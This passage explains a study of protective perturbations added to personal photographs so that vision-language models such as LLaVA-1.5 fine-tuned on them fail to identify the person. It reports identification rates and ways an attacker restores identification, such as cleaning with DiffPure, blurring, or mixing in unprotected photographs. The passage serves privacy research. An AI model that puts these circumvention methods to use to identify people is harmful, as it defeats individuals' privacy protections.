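Here $z$ is the vector of the original photograph, $z'$ is the vector of the altered one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. The first term pushes $z'$ away from $z$, and the second pulls it towards the exact opposite of $z$. A model fine-tuned on the altered photographs learns to connect the person's name with vectors that ordinary photographs of that person don't produce.

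The researchers tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with seven kinds of scene, such as couples, colleagues and people with their pets or cars. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the fine-tuned model identified the person, in the simplest scene and with general questions.

| Share of photographs protected | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0 |
| 20% | 84.6 |
| 60% | 58.6 |
| 80% | 50.7 |
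| All | 2.1 |

The protection works very well when it covers every photograph, but loses most of its effect when even a fifth are unprotected. This is a serious weakness because most people already have unaltered photographs online, and friends and employers post more.

An attacker can also clean the photographs before fine-tuning. When every photograph was protected, cleaning with DiffPure raised the identification rate from 2.1 to 28.2 percent, and blurring raised it to 32.4 percent. Cleaning restored only part of the attack's effectiveness, but an attacker could combine cleaning with a few unprotected photographs.

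Miao and colleagues found similar protection on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they computed the alterations separately for each model. A person who posts a photograph doesn't know which model a future attacker will use, so the protection would have to transfer between models, which they didn't test. They also questioned the fine-tuned model with unprotected photographs. If someone asked about a protected photograph instead, its vector might resemble those the model had learned from, and the model might give the name.
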